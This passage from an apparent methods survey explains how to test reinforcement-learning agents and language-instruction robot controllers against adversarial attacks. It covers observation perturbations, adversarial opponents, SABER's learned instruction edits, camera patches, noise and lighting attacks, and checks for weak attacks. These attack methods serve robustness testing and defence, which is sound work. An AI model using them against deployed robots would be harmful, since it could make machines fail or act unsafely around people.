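| StarCraft, 27 marines | 94% | 23% | 39% | 28% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 100% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

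AdapAM did more damage than the hostile teammate in all four tasks, perhaps because it could pick a new target at every step. Random changes to every agent did almost as much damage as AdapAM, but they were two to three times as large as AdapAM's changes. The comparison doesn't include random changes of AdapAM's size to a single agent, so it doesn't show how much of AdapAM's damage comes from choosing the changes well.

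Andam and colleagues give their two attackers even less information. The one who can read observations uses the Misalign attack. This attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations, then looks for small changes that make the prediction as wrong as possible. If two robots have to intercept a target together, for example, the changes may make each robot see the target in a different place. The attack worked with as few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations.

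The attacker who can't read observations uses the Hadamard attack, which adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's readings. The agents' patterns are perpendicular. For two agents with four readings each, the signs could be (+, +, +, +) and (+, −, +, −), which give zero when multiplied position by position and summed. This pushes the agents' observations apart without the attacker knowing those observations.

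In six of ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of these attacks matched or beat an attack through an imitated policy, even though that attack also needed the agents' actions. In two of six StarCraft tasks, Misalign came close to a white-box attack, while Hadamard struggled to beat random noise in three. The noise was a demanding baseline because Andam and colleagues tried five kinds and used the most harmful one at each budget.

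They also recommend measuring episode length, since a team may finish its task but take much longer. In one food-gathering task, Misalign made episodes 6% longer at a budget of 0.1 and 286% longer at 0.75.

### Scoring against an ordinary opponent

When an adversary beats an agent, either the agent has a flaw or the adversary is simply good at the game. To separate the two, the tester plays the same agent against a competent ordinary opponent with the same body and calculates

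margin = adversary's win rate − ordinary opponent's win rate.

In *You Shall Not Pass*, the margin was 86 − 47 = 39 points. The humanoid sumo adversary won 62% of its games, but its margin was negative, so that win rate is not evidence of a special weakness. The ordinary opponent should be the strongest available. Developers who trained with self-play already have a suitable opponent, but an outside tester may have to train one.

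Tests should also include opponents that move at random or lie limp, because some games are easy to win by doing nothing. In the penalty shoot-out, such goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of games. Bui and colleagues measured a 48% win rate in this game for Gleave and colleagues' method. That is weak evidence of a successful attack, even though the ordinary goalkeeper in Bui and colleagues' tests won only 28%.

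When games can end in a draw, evaluations need to report the agent's win rate as well as the adversary's, because an adversary can hurt the agent without winning. In four-legged sumo, Bui and colleagues tested an adversary that won only 2% of games, compared with 39% for the ordinary opponent. But it forced so many draws that the agent's win rate dropped from 44% to 19%.

The adversary can also be tested against other players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) look for a circle in which the adversary beats the agent, the agent beats a baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, but lost to human amateurs. A ranking by general skill can't explain these results, so the adversary must be exploiting a specific weakness. This attacker had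 more access than Gleave and colleagues' did, because it could run KataGo's network on any position while planning its moves.

In Go, the baseline player can face the adversary directly. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversary and the ordinary opponent are both blockers, so the tester needs a second runner to face the adversary. The masked runner filled this role. It did worse than the normal runner against ordinary blockers but beat the adversary 99% of the time.

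A test of whether an adversary is a strong player or only exploits a weakness in its victim should include an opponent built differently from the victim, such as a person or a competent rule-based controller. Wang and colleagues' adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, because those programs shared the victim's weakness. If they had tested it only on those programs, it might have looked like a very strong player.

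Evaluations should report an adversary's win rate together with the computing power used to train it, because anyone could beat an agent by training a better player for longer. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

If the developers repair the agent, the old adversary is no longer a fair test of it. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against its adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had originally, this time by lying on the ground and tripping it.

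## Testing robots that follow language instructions

An opponent in a game can influence an agent only by moving, but if a robot takes written instructions, an attacker can also mislead it by changing a few words. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take such instructions, as do navigation agents, which find their way through a building from directions such as "pass the sofa and stop at the stairs". Separate benchmarks, such as *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026), test whether these robots refuse harmful commands.

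### What changes for the tester

These robots have two input channels, the camera and the instruction. Each channel needs its own tests, because a model that handles visual changes well may not handle new wording well. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, the models ranked differently on the two.

The attacker also gets less feedback. The walker's adversary received a reward at every step, while an attacker on LIBERO's robot-arm tasks may learn only whether the robot succeeded. If the robot succeeds despite ten attacks, the attacker can't tell from that alone which one came closest to working. Most attackers therefore use a finer signal, such as the robot's distance from its goal or the probability it gave to each action. Each of these signals is extra access, so it belongs in the threat model.

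Running episodes is slow and can be expensive. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robotics company XDOF runs 480 real trials a day on six two-armed workstations. That is enough to run each of its 16 tasks 30 times, so testing one model with and without a single attack would take two days. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, paid about $5 per episode to have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a real two-armed robot. At that price, an attack that tries 200 variants of one instruction would cost about $1,000.

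### General language models as robot controllers

Some of the best robot controllers are now general language models such as GPT-6 Astra. In the index of robot policies behind Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models rank first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Outside testers can reach these models only through an interface, so they cannot use gradient attacks.

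Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model first practised in five scenes and could save notes and code. It then attempted ten new scenes, each time starting from a fresh copy of the saved files. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

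The test was run without an attacker, so it provides the baseline that an attack test would need. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, so an attack could cause a large drop in its success rate on these tasks. Loading a dishwasher is useless for testing attacks, because all the models together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 episodes. Artificial Analysis also gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, which would let a tester detect an attack's effect on some tasks that the robot rarely completes.

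The saved notes are a third input channel. An attacker who could alter them, or the practice scenes they came from, might affect all ten later episodes without tampering with the camera or the instruction.

A tester also has to record how the model connects to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. Two tests that connect the same model to a robot in different ways are therefore testing different systems.

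### SABER: an attacker that learns to edit instructions

*SABER* attacks only the instruction. The attacker is a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with no access to the robot model's parameters or gradients. It learns from rollouts, complete episodes run with an edited instruction.

For each training episode, the robot first carries out the original instruction, and the program records whether it succeeded, how many steps it took and how many constraints it violated. The attacker then edits the instruction with tools that change single characters, replace words or insert clauses. It can make up to four tool calls and change up to 200 characters. The robot runs again with the edited text, and the attacker's reward is

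reward = damage − λ · visibility,

where visibility grows with the number of tool calls and changed characters, and λ sets how much they count. The damage depends on the goal, and a separate attacker trains for each of three goals. For task failure, the damage is 1 if the robot succeeded with the original instruction and failed with the edited one, and 0 otherwise. For the other two goals, it grows with the number of extra steps or extra violations.

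The training algorithm, GRPO, has the attacker make several attempts on the same episode and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score about the same and the attacker learns little. So the attacker first trains on examples of tool use that GPT-5 mini produced.

The attacker trained against one VLA, π0.5, on seven tasks from each of the four LIBERO suites. The test covered π0.5 and five other models on the remaining three tasks per suite, with five episodes per task. The table gives averages over the six models. Each ratio is the figure under attack divided by the figure without an attack.

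| Suite | Success, no attack | Success, attacked | Length of action sequence (ratio) | Constraint violations (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| Goal | 100.0% | 51.1% | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| All | 93.9% | 73.3% | 1.55 | 1.33 |

According to the paper's summary, the attack reduced task success by 20.6%, lengthened action sequences by 55% and raised constraint violations by 33%. The drop in task success is in percentage points, from 93.9% to 73.3%, which is a relative drop of 22%. The other two figures are relative increases, from an average of 184 to 282 steps per sequence and from 618 to 823 violations per episode.

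The violation count is hard to interpret. Without an attack, the robots committed more than three violations per step, so the count probably includes a lot of ordinary contact with objects. Longer episodes also leave more time for violations. A rate per step would correct for episode length, but the results include only totals. Sequence length is also hard to interpret, because a robot that fails usually continues until time runs out.

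LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, accounts for about 60% of the lost successes. On LIBERO-Object, two of the six models lost none, which fits the earlier finding by Fei and colleagues that models can often ignore the text.

Training made the attacker only slightly better at lowering task success. The trained attacker lowered it by 16.7 points, compared with 14.5 for GPT-5 mini, which had the same tools but no special training. With 60 test episodes per model, that is a difference of about one episode. The main benefit of training was smaller edits. The trained attacker changed 76 characters on average, while GPT-5 mini changed 169. A tester who doesn't mind conspicuous edits could therefore skip the training.

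The attack also worked slightly better on models it hadn't trained against. Success fell by 16.7 points for π0.5, the model it trained against, and by an average of 21.3 points for the other five. All six models may share a weakness, but the same pattern would appear if some of the edits changed the instruction's meaning, because a robot that followed the new instruction would fail the old task.

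### Does the edited instruction still mean the same task?

If an edit to the instruction changes which mug the robot should pick up, and the robot picks up the newly named mug, the program that checks for success records a failure even though the robot did what the instruction asked. This result shows that someone who controls the instructions can control the robot, which may matter for security, but it is not a failure of robustness.

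SABER's tools can swap an object's attributes, add constraints and insert new objectives, so some of its edits may well change the task. The visibility penalty doesn't prevent this, because it counts only characters and tool calls. On LIBERO-Goal, an edit might name another task that the robot can carry out in the same scene. The 49-point drop on this suite could therefore include some runs in which the robot correctly followed the edited instruction, and the paper describes no check that would separate these from runs in which it failed to follow the instruction.

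The number of changed characters does not reliably show whether the task has changed. In tests without an attacker, Watts and Cui (2026) found in *Rephrase Before You Act* that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Results for a π0 model trained on rephrased instructions still varied by up to 61 points between similar wordings.

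LIBERO-Para is a good model for a test that meets the same-task condition. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes it as keeping the scene and the success criteria fixed and changing only the words for the action or the object. SABER's 51% on LIBERO-Goal lies within the 46–76% range of the earlier LIBERO-Para results, so ordinary rewording may do about as much damage as a trained attacker. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

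Some tests deliberately change the task. *RedVLA* (2026) reverses instructions, for example from opening a drawer to closing it, or replaces them with unrelated ones. A robot that still completes the original task has failed, so the success test has to change with the instruction.

To check whether an attack meets the same-task condition, a tester can show people the scene with the original and edited instructions and ask whether both call for the same outcome. These judges shouldn't know what the robot did. Suppose an attacker edits 100 instructions that the robot normally carries out, and the robot fails on 40 of the edited versions. If the judges say that 60 of the edits keep the same outcome, and the robot failed on 15 of those, the robustness failure rate is 15/60, or 25%, instead of 40%. For the 40 edits the judges rejected, the tester should record what the robot did, because stopping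 may be the right response to an instruction that makes no sense.

### Leaving out context without an attacker

Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *VAGUEBENCH*, applied such a check to 1,303 pairs of household instructions. Their benchmark only removes details that the robot shouldn't need, for example by shortening "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". It has no optimising attacker and adds no misleading statements. Three annotators judged each pair independently, and the team kept a pair only if all three agreed that the goal was the same and the short version was still clear.

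The paper tests four models that can process images and text, along with two methods for turning a model's plans into actions. Average success fell from 39.7% to 31.8%, a drop of about 8 percentage points. The 19.65% in the paper's summary is the average relative drop. The models are now old. GPT-4o, which did best with full instructions, fell from 49.1% to 39.5%.

The type of failure also matters. Standing still because of an empty plan and moving the wrong object both count as failures, but standing still is usually safer. The model's share of empty plans rose by an average of 5.5 points.

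Qu and colleagues also tried one pair of instructions on a real robot arm. The arm placed earphones on a table in 5 of 10 trials when the instruction gave their number and location, and in 1 of 10 when it didn't. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. The arm often failed by choosing the wrong objects, so the shorter instruction may also have been ambiguous in that scene. Judges should therefore see the scene the robot faces, including any similar objects nearby.

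### What a "model-agnostic" patch requires

Most visual attacks on VLAs put a patterned patch in the camera's view. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents one called EDPA. A VLA's visual encoder turns small squares of the camera image into embeddings, lists of numbers that the rest of the model uses to interpret the scene. EDPA adjusts the patch to make these embeddings differ as much as possible from those of the image without the patch, and to change how closely they match the embeddings of the words in the instruction.

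"Model-agnostic" means that the same method works on different models without knowledge of their overall design or of the robot. The attacker still needs the parameters of the target's encoders, which Xu and colleagues list as a requirement. EDPA doesn't need the large language model that follows the encoders, or any actions. It therefore requires less than earlier patch attacks, but it can't be run on a robot whose model is entirely closed.

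The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, or 5%. The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites.

| Model | No patch | Patch of random noise | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

OpenVLA is much more fragile than the other two models. It has only one camera, while the others also have one on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues think the second view may help, but the models differ in other ways too. For the models with two cameras, the researchers pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. One printed sticker couldn't reproduce this, since the two cameras would see it from different positions.

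Retraining OpenVLA's encoder on EDPA patches raised task success under EDPA from 0% to 34%, but success under UADA, an older white-box attack, reached only 22%. Testing the retrained model with EDPA alone would have made it look more robust than it was.

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, removed the need for the target's encoder. Their attacker has only some typical images and instructions and the target's ancestor, which is the public vision-language model that developers adapted to control the robot. The resulting patches substantially reduced success on some VLAs. They had almost no effect on models that had changed a great deal during robot training, or on models that produce actions through repeated small refinements.

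Patch tests need a control because any patch can hide an object that the robot needs to see. In the same study, a plain grey patch reduced OpenVLA's average success rate from 68.8% to 48.2%, about as much as random noise did. Only a larger drop than the grey patch causes is evidence that a patch's pattern matters.

The attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) instead designs the surface of a ball in the robot's workspace by searching with only the robot model's outputs. Both cameras see the same ball, which is closer to what a real attacker could arrange.

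### Noise in a navigation agent's view

*AdvNav* adds a cloudy pattern, similar to haze or dust on the lens, to every frame that a navigation agent sees. The attacker has no gradients, but in each query it sees the probability the agent gives to every possible move. At the end of the episode, it also learns how far from its goal the agent stopped and how efficient the route was. This final feedback requires knowing the correct route, and an ordinary interface might return only the chosen move, without the probabilities.

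For each instruction, the attacker starts with ten noise patterns and runs the agent with each. The attacker then adds the most harmful pattern to the current noise, recombines the best patterns into new ones, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. Attacking one instruction can therefore take up to 200 episodes, though the average was closer to 70.

The main target was HAMT, an agent from before large language models were used to follow such instructions. The attack made HAMT fail in 49.7% of the episodes where it had succeeded without the attack. The percentages for the eleven test buildings imply that HAMT completed 1,487 of 2,349 instructions (63%) without the attack and about 32% with it. They also imply that the attack's 100% success rate in one building is based on only six episodes.

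Two agents based on language models fared worse. The attack made an agent running on Qwen3-VL fail 66% of the tasks it had completed without the attack, and one running on GPT-4V fail 87%. But random noise, with its strength tuned to each instruction, caused failure rates of 59% and 77% on the same measure, so most of the damage doesn't depend on the attack's special pattern.

The attack's success depended heavily on the feedback it received. On a smaller set of instructions, it succeeded 48% of the time with both kinds of feedback, 46% with action probabilities alone, and 31% with only the final distance and route efficiency. A random search succeeded 23% of the time. An attacker who can't see the probabilities therefore loses most of the attack's advantage over random search, so a tester should say which version of the attack they ran.

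### Changing the lights

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, gave their attacker control of a single lamp that lights the whole simulated home. Each query returns the robot's position and heading. The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker runs the episode with slightly brighter and slightly darker light, keeps whichever leads the robot further from its goal, and repeats. Later steps count for more because the robot has less time to recover from them.
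2. At each step, the attacker compares what the robot would do next with the lamp on and off, and chooses whichever turns it further from the goal.

In the second stage, the attacker needs a simulator to try both options before committing to one. Someone at the light switch of a real house couldn't do this, so the attack requires much more access than control of a lamp.

Li and colleagues tested two agents, SPOC and FLaRe. Of the episodes that succeeded in normal light, they report the percentage that failed under attack. The success rates in the table are calculated from these percentages, assuming that every episode that failed in normal light would also fail under attack.

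| Agent and task | Success, normal light | Successes lost, random brightness | Successes lost, full attack | Success, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 53% | 23% | 96% | 2% |
| SPOC, visit every room | 48% | 24% | 71% | 14% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 83% | 12% | 53% | 39% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 55% | 17% | 94% | 4% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 74% | 15% | 75% | 19% |

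Turning the lamp off can leave the robot with very little to see, so a failure may not reveal a flaw in the agent. As a control, Li and colleagues switched the lamp the same number of times at random moments. In the object search task, this made SPOC fail 86% of the searches it had completed without the attack. Choosing the moments carefully added only 10 percentage points to that failure rate, compared with 19 for FLaRe's fetching task.

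The first stage also stops as soon as the robot fails, which may be due to chance rather than the light. A robot that succeeds at a task 95% of the time would fail at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time, even if the light had no effect. The published percentages suggest that SPOC's successes without the attack varied between runs, from about 99 to 106 out of 200. A fair control would rerun the robot in normal light as many times as the attack does.

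### Why these results can't be ranked

The attacks differ in what they change, what they need and which robots they target.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Success without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | Up to 200 characters of the instruction | Outcomes of training episodes on one model | 93.9% to 73.3%, six VLAs |
| EDPA | 5% of each camera image | Parameters of the target's encoders | 85.4% to 53.9%, π0 |
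| AdvNav | Every frame | Action probabilities, final distance and route efficiency, up to 200 episodes per instruction | 63% to 32%, HAMT |
| Lighting attack | Brightness of one lamp | Position, heading, goal and a simulator that can look ahead | 83% to 39%, FLaRe finding objects |

Even two attacks on the same model are hard to compare. π0's success fell by 26.7 points under SABER and by 31.5 under EDPA, but SABER's figure comes from 60 episodes on 12 tasks, while EDPA's comes from three runs of 2,000 episodes on 40 tasks. There is also no standard way to compare the size of a text change, measured in characters, with the size of an image change, measured in pixels.

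The same model's success rate without an attack can also differ between studies. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA succeeded 88.0% of the time in Xu and colleagues' tests and 68.8% in Pang and colleagues'. That gap is nearly as large as SABER's average effect, so one study's results under attack can't be compared with another's results without an attack.

These studies use "attack success rate" in all three senses described earlier. In SABER it is a drop in percentage points, and in AdvNav and the lighting study it is the share of clean successes lost. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a patch attack on OpenVLA, it is the failure rate, which is 23.5% with no attack, 39.5% with an unoptimised patch and 86.0% with the black-box attack.

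A fair comparison would run every attack on the same released model, with the same starting arrangements and the same limit on episodes. Each attack would also need an unoptimised control that uses the same channel: a harmless rewording for instructions, a grey patch for images, or a random brightness for the lamp.

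## Telling a robust agent from a weak attack

Comparing an attack with a grey patch or a harmless rewording shows whether the attack does more than add clutter, but not whether a better attack would have done far more damage. This limitation matters most when an agent does well under attack, because either the agent is robust or the attack is weak.

Let W be the agent's expected return under the worst attack within the budget, and A its expected return under the attack that the tester ran. The worst attack does at least as much damage as any other, so

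W ≤ A.

A low value of A therefore proves that the agent is weak against an attacker with that budget, but a high value proves very little about robustness, since W could be anywhere below it.

In 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, their SA-PPO agent for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, had a return of 4292 without an attack and 4662 under the action-difference attack. A tester who ran only that attack would have reported that the agent was robust. The learned adversary, with the same budget, cut the return to 2511.

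### Comparing the attack with noise

The easiest check is to replace the attack with random noise of the same size. If the noise does as much damage, the attack's search has found nothing useful.

Random noise and an attack can respect the same limit, ε, and still differ in size. Uniform noise between −ε and +ε has a typical size of ε/√3, or 58% of ε, while a gradient attack often shifts every reading by exactly +ε or −ε, a change about 1.7 times as large. Noise that adds +ε or −ε to each reading at random removes this difference. Fan and colleagues ran both kinds of noise.

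The attacked return also has to be lower than the clean return. On the SA-PPO Ant agent, the action-difference attack produced a return of 4662, which was lower than the 4986 with noise but higher than the 4292 without an attack, so the attack helped the robot. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the critic-based attack failed both comparisons. It left the SA-PPO agent with a return of 3789, compared with 3705 without an attack and 2710 with noise.

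### Checking that damage grows with the budget

An attacker with a larger budget can still make every change that a smaller budget allows, so W cannot rise as ε grows. If the attacked return rises by more than chance would explain, the larger-budget attack has missed something that the smaller-budget attack found. The tester should then run the smaller attack again and report the lowest return from any budget up to ε.

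The same reasoning applies to safety violations. In the DroneCircle task, total violations under Fan and colleagues' attack fell when the budget doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, because more episodes ended early. A budget of 0.10 also allows the smaller changes, which caused more violations, so the total measured at 0.10 can't be the worst for that budget.

Another test is to give the attacker a very large budget. Once ε covers a sensor's whole range, the attacker can replace the sensor's readings with anything, including a constant value. The agent's worst return is then at most what it earns on constant readings. If its return under attack stays above that level, the attack isn't working properly.

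An attack that does more damage as its budget grows may still be weak. On DroneRun, violations under the demonstration-guided attack rose with every increase in the budget, but uniform noise caused about twice as many at the middle budget.

### Giving the attack more training

A learned adversary may have stopped improving because it found the worst attack, or because its training got stuck. To distinguish the two, the tester can train the adversary for twice as many steps, restart from other random seeds, and change the learning rate. If the agent's lowest return keeps falling, the adversary hasn't yet found the worst attack.

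Running a different kind of attack is a stronger check. If that attack does more damage with the same budget, the learned adversary was not trained well enough. Zhang and colleagues tested 28 combinations of task and training method, and in 5 of them the Robust Sarsa attack reduced the return further than the best learned adversary did. Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

Those five agents include 4 of the 12 that had trained against a learned adversary and 1 of the 16 that had not. Training against one kind of attacker may have made the agents look better against that kind than against others. A test should therefore include at least one attack unlike any in the agent's training, and outside testers should ask developers what that training included.

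### Comparing with a white-box attack

Published results show that attacks using the agent's parameters (white-box attacks) don't set an upper limit on the damage. A black-box attack that does nearly as much harm as a white-box one may therefore still leave stronger attacks to find. The table gives returns under attack for the image-based agents in Huang and colleagues' study of SEBA. C&W and projected gradient descent (PGD) both come from image classification.

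| Task | No attack | PGD, white-box | C&W, white-box | Critic-based, white-box | Action-difference, white-box | SimBA, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 183 | 118 | 29 | 52 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 439 | 231 | 150 | 69 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 134 | 117 | 39 | 33 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 332 | 214 | 26 | 2.7 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 4.9 |

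SimBA, which has no access to gradients, did more damage than PGD on four of the five tasks. On three of them, it also beat the best white-box attack in the table.

The reason is that PGD follows the gradient of whatever loss the tester gives it, and that loss isn't the return. For an image classifier, the loss is the error on the correct label, which is what the attacker wants to increase. In a controller, a false image changes the action, the action changes the robot's next state, and the return depends on all the states that follow. The agent's parameters give the gradient only for the first step, from image to action. The later steps depend on the physics of the environment, so the tester has to use a substitute for the return, such as the change in the action.

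SimBA also relies on a substitute instead of minimising the return itself. White-box access helps an attacker do better on the substitute, but that doesn't guarantee a lower return. SimBA also evaluated the agent 400 times per step and PGD only 20 times, which may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the action-difference attack used 11 evaluations and did more damage than PGD on every task.

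White-box attacks can fail for technical reasons too. If the loss is the squared change in the action, its gradient is zero at the clean observation, so a search that starts there never moves unless its first step is random. The gradients may also leave out part of the controller. In Fan and colleagues' MetaDrive test, the simulated car had a speed filter that adjusted the network's commands, but the two action-difference attacks computed gradients for the network alone.

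Someone with white-box access can also run every black-box attack, so the strongest white-box attacker is at least as strong as the strongest black-box one. But a white-box column in a table shows results for only one method, and the agent's true worst-case performance may be much lower.

If the white-box version of an attack does much more damage than the black-box version with the same objective, the black-box version was too weak. On DroneRun, for example, the demonstration-guided attack did about four times as much damage when it used the agent's own gradients as when it used a surrogate. If the white-box version does no better, the tester has learned little about the worst case.

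An outside tester can't run this comparison on a closed agent, but can instead train an ordinary agent with no defence for the same task and attack it in the same way. If the attack doesn't harm that agent either, its failure against the closed agent isn't evidence that the closed agent is robust.

### Defences that can mislead a test

Developers have several ways to make an agent more robust, and each tends to do best against the attack that most resembles its training.

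SA-PPO uses smoothness regularisation. During training, the agent maximises

return − κ · max over s̃ in B(s) of D(π(s), π(s̃)),

where B(s) is the set of false observations within the budget, D is a distance between two sets of action probabilities, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the largest change in action that any false observation can cause, which is precisely what the action-difference attack tries to maximise. That attack is therefore a poor test of an SA-PPO agent.

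An agent can get a poor return even when an attack barely changes its actions. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes two policies that both get an agent home safely when nobody interferes. One takes a route right next to a bomb, where a tiny change in action is enough to cause disaster, while the other stays well away from it. A smoothness penalty limits the change in action but doesn't teach the agent to take the safer route.

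A stronger penalty doesn't solve this, and it lowers performance. On Hopper, the SA-PPO agent's clean return was 3705 with κ = 0.03 and 1436 with κ = 1. No value of κ that Zhang and colleagues tried made SA-PPO as robust on Hopper as their best agents trained against an adversary.

That method, ATLA, alternates between training the adversary against a fixed agent and training the agent against a fixed adversary. While it trains, the agent never sees the true state, so some ATLA agents have a memory of earlier observations, which had helped in the gridworld. The table gives returns on Ant.

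| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Action-difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4292 | 4986 | 4662 | 3412 | 2511 |
| ATLA-PPO | 4894 | 4541 | 1891 | 842 | 33 |
| ATLA-PPO with memory | 5612 | 5390 | 3903 | 1096 | 716 |
| ATLA-PPO with memory and a smoothness penalty | 5359 | 5366 | 5240 | 4136 | 3765 |

The third agent kept 70% of its clean return under the action-difference attack but only 13% under the learned adversary, which shows how much the choice of attack matters. Memory alone gave little protection. An ordinary PPO agent with an LSTM, trained without an adversary, fell to a return of −513 under the learned adversary.

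These results are old, and later methods have improved on them. They are still useful because each agent faced the same six types of attack, so we can see what a weaker test would have missed.

An agent can also adapt too closely to its training adversary. Liang and colleagues examined a simulated walker that had trained against PA-AD. Under attack, it earned a high return by hopping on one leg, which they think may be a sign that it overfit to that attacker. Their own walker lowered its body instead. Watching videos of a defended agent takes a few minutes and may suggest which attack to try next.

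Their method, WocaR-RL, trains no adversary. It computes bounds on the actions that false observations could cause, then trains a second critic to estimate the return if the worst of those actions follows at every step:

target = r + γ · min over a′ in the possible actions of Q(s′, a′).

This would give a floor on the worst-case return if the calculations were exact, but Q is a neural network with its own errors, so the result is only an estimate. Computing the bounds also requires the agent's parameters, which an outside tester lacks. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar critic for attacks that alter motor commands.

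### Defended agents under the demonstration-guided attack

Fan and colleagues ran their attack, which uses no queries, on six kinds of defended agent. One had trained with uniform noise on its observations. Two had trained against attacks that use the agent's critics, one to raise its reward and the other to raise its safety cost. The last three had smoothness penalties and keep their original labels (kl, klmc and klmr). The table gives violations per episode at ε = 0.10.

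| Agent | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against reward-raising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against cost-raising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained with uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty, kl | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty, klmc | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness penalty, klmr | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

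On CarCircle, where a car drives in a circle, noise training reduced violations under attack by only a quarter. But a test with random noise would have made the first three defences look excellent, because under noise they cut violations from 48 per episode to between 0.1 and 15.

On DroneRun, noise training probably didn't make the drone four times as dangerous, even though the attack caused 259 violations on the noise-trained drone and 65.6 on the undefended one. The 65.6 comes from the attack that did worse than uniform noise. With the agent's own gradients, the same objective caused 267 violations on the undefended drone. The two drones may be equally fragile, with the attack happening to transfer well to only one of them, so the results can't show whether noise training made any difference.

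The klmc penalty gives much better evidence of a robust agent. On CarCircle, violations fell to 0.8 per episode, about as many as the undefended car commits without an attack. When Fan and colleagues gave the attack the defended agent's gradients, violations rose only to 7.5, compared with 100.7 for the undefended car. They also trained new attacker models for each agent and found that these fitted about as well as before, so poor training does not obviously explain why the attack failed.

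Recordings of undefended agents sometimes made a stronger attack, however. When Fan and colleagues used them against the defended agents, the attack beat random noise in 40 of 54 conditions. For three of the nine agents in the first three defended rows, these recordings did more damage at every budget than recordings of the agent itself. An attacker with this access could therefore do more damage than the table shows.

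The smoothness penalties also made the agents worse at their tasks. On DroneRun, clean return fell from 1137 to 553. The table omits one variant because its clean return was close to zero. DroneRun counts a violation when the drone leaves the corridor or flies too fast, so a drone that barely moves rarely commits one. Part of the drop in violations may therefore come from the drone moving less.

Caution can be a reasonable defence if it lowers the return only slightly. Fan and colleagues also tested cars trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, to drive down a corridor more slowly. Their return without an attack was 7% to 15% lower, and they had no violations at attack budgets up to 0.10, even when the attack used their gradients. At 0.20, they had 29 to 68 violations per episode, compared with 257 for the ordinary car. These cars had no special protection against false readings, but they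 stayed further from the speed limit, so an attacker had to cause a larger error to push them over it.

### Smoothing the early steps more

For attackers who want a particular behaviour instead of a low return, Yamabe and colleagues proved a bound on the possible gain that holds whatever the behaviour is. Let G be the attacker's extra reward from interfering and R the largest reward the attacker can get in one step. Then

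(G / (√2 · R))² ≤ Σ γᵗ/(1 − γ) · Kₜ, summed over all steps t,

where Kₜ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's normal and attacked action probabilities at step t. Because of the factor γᵗ, changes early in an episode contribute most to the bound.

Their defence, time-discounted regularisation, multiplies the smoothness penalty at step t by γᵗ, so the agent has to act steadily at the start but has more freedom later. This should reduce performance less. On ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks, the defended arms averaged 28.2% more clean return than SA-PPO arms. Two tasks with gains of 82.5% and 96.5% raise this average, and the median gain was about 13%.

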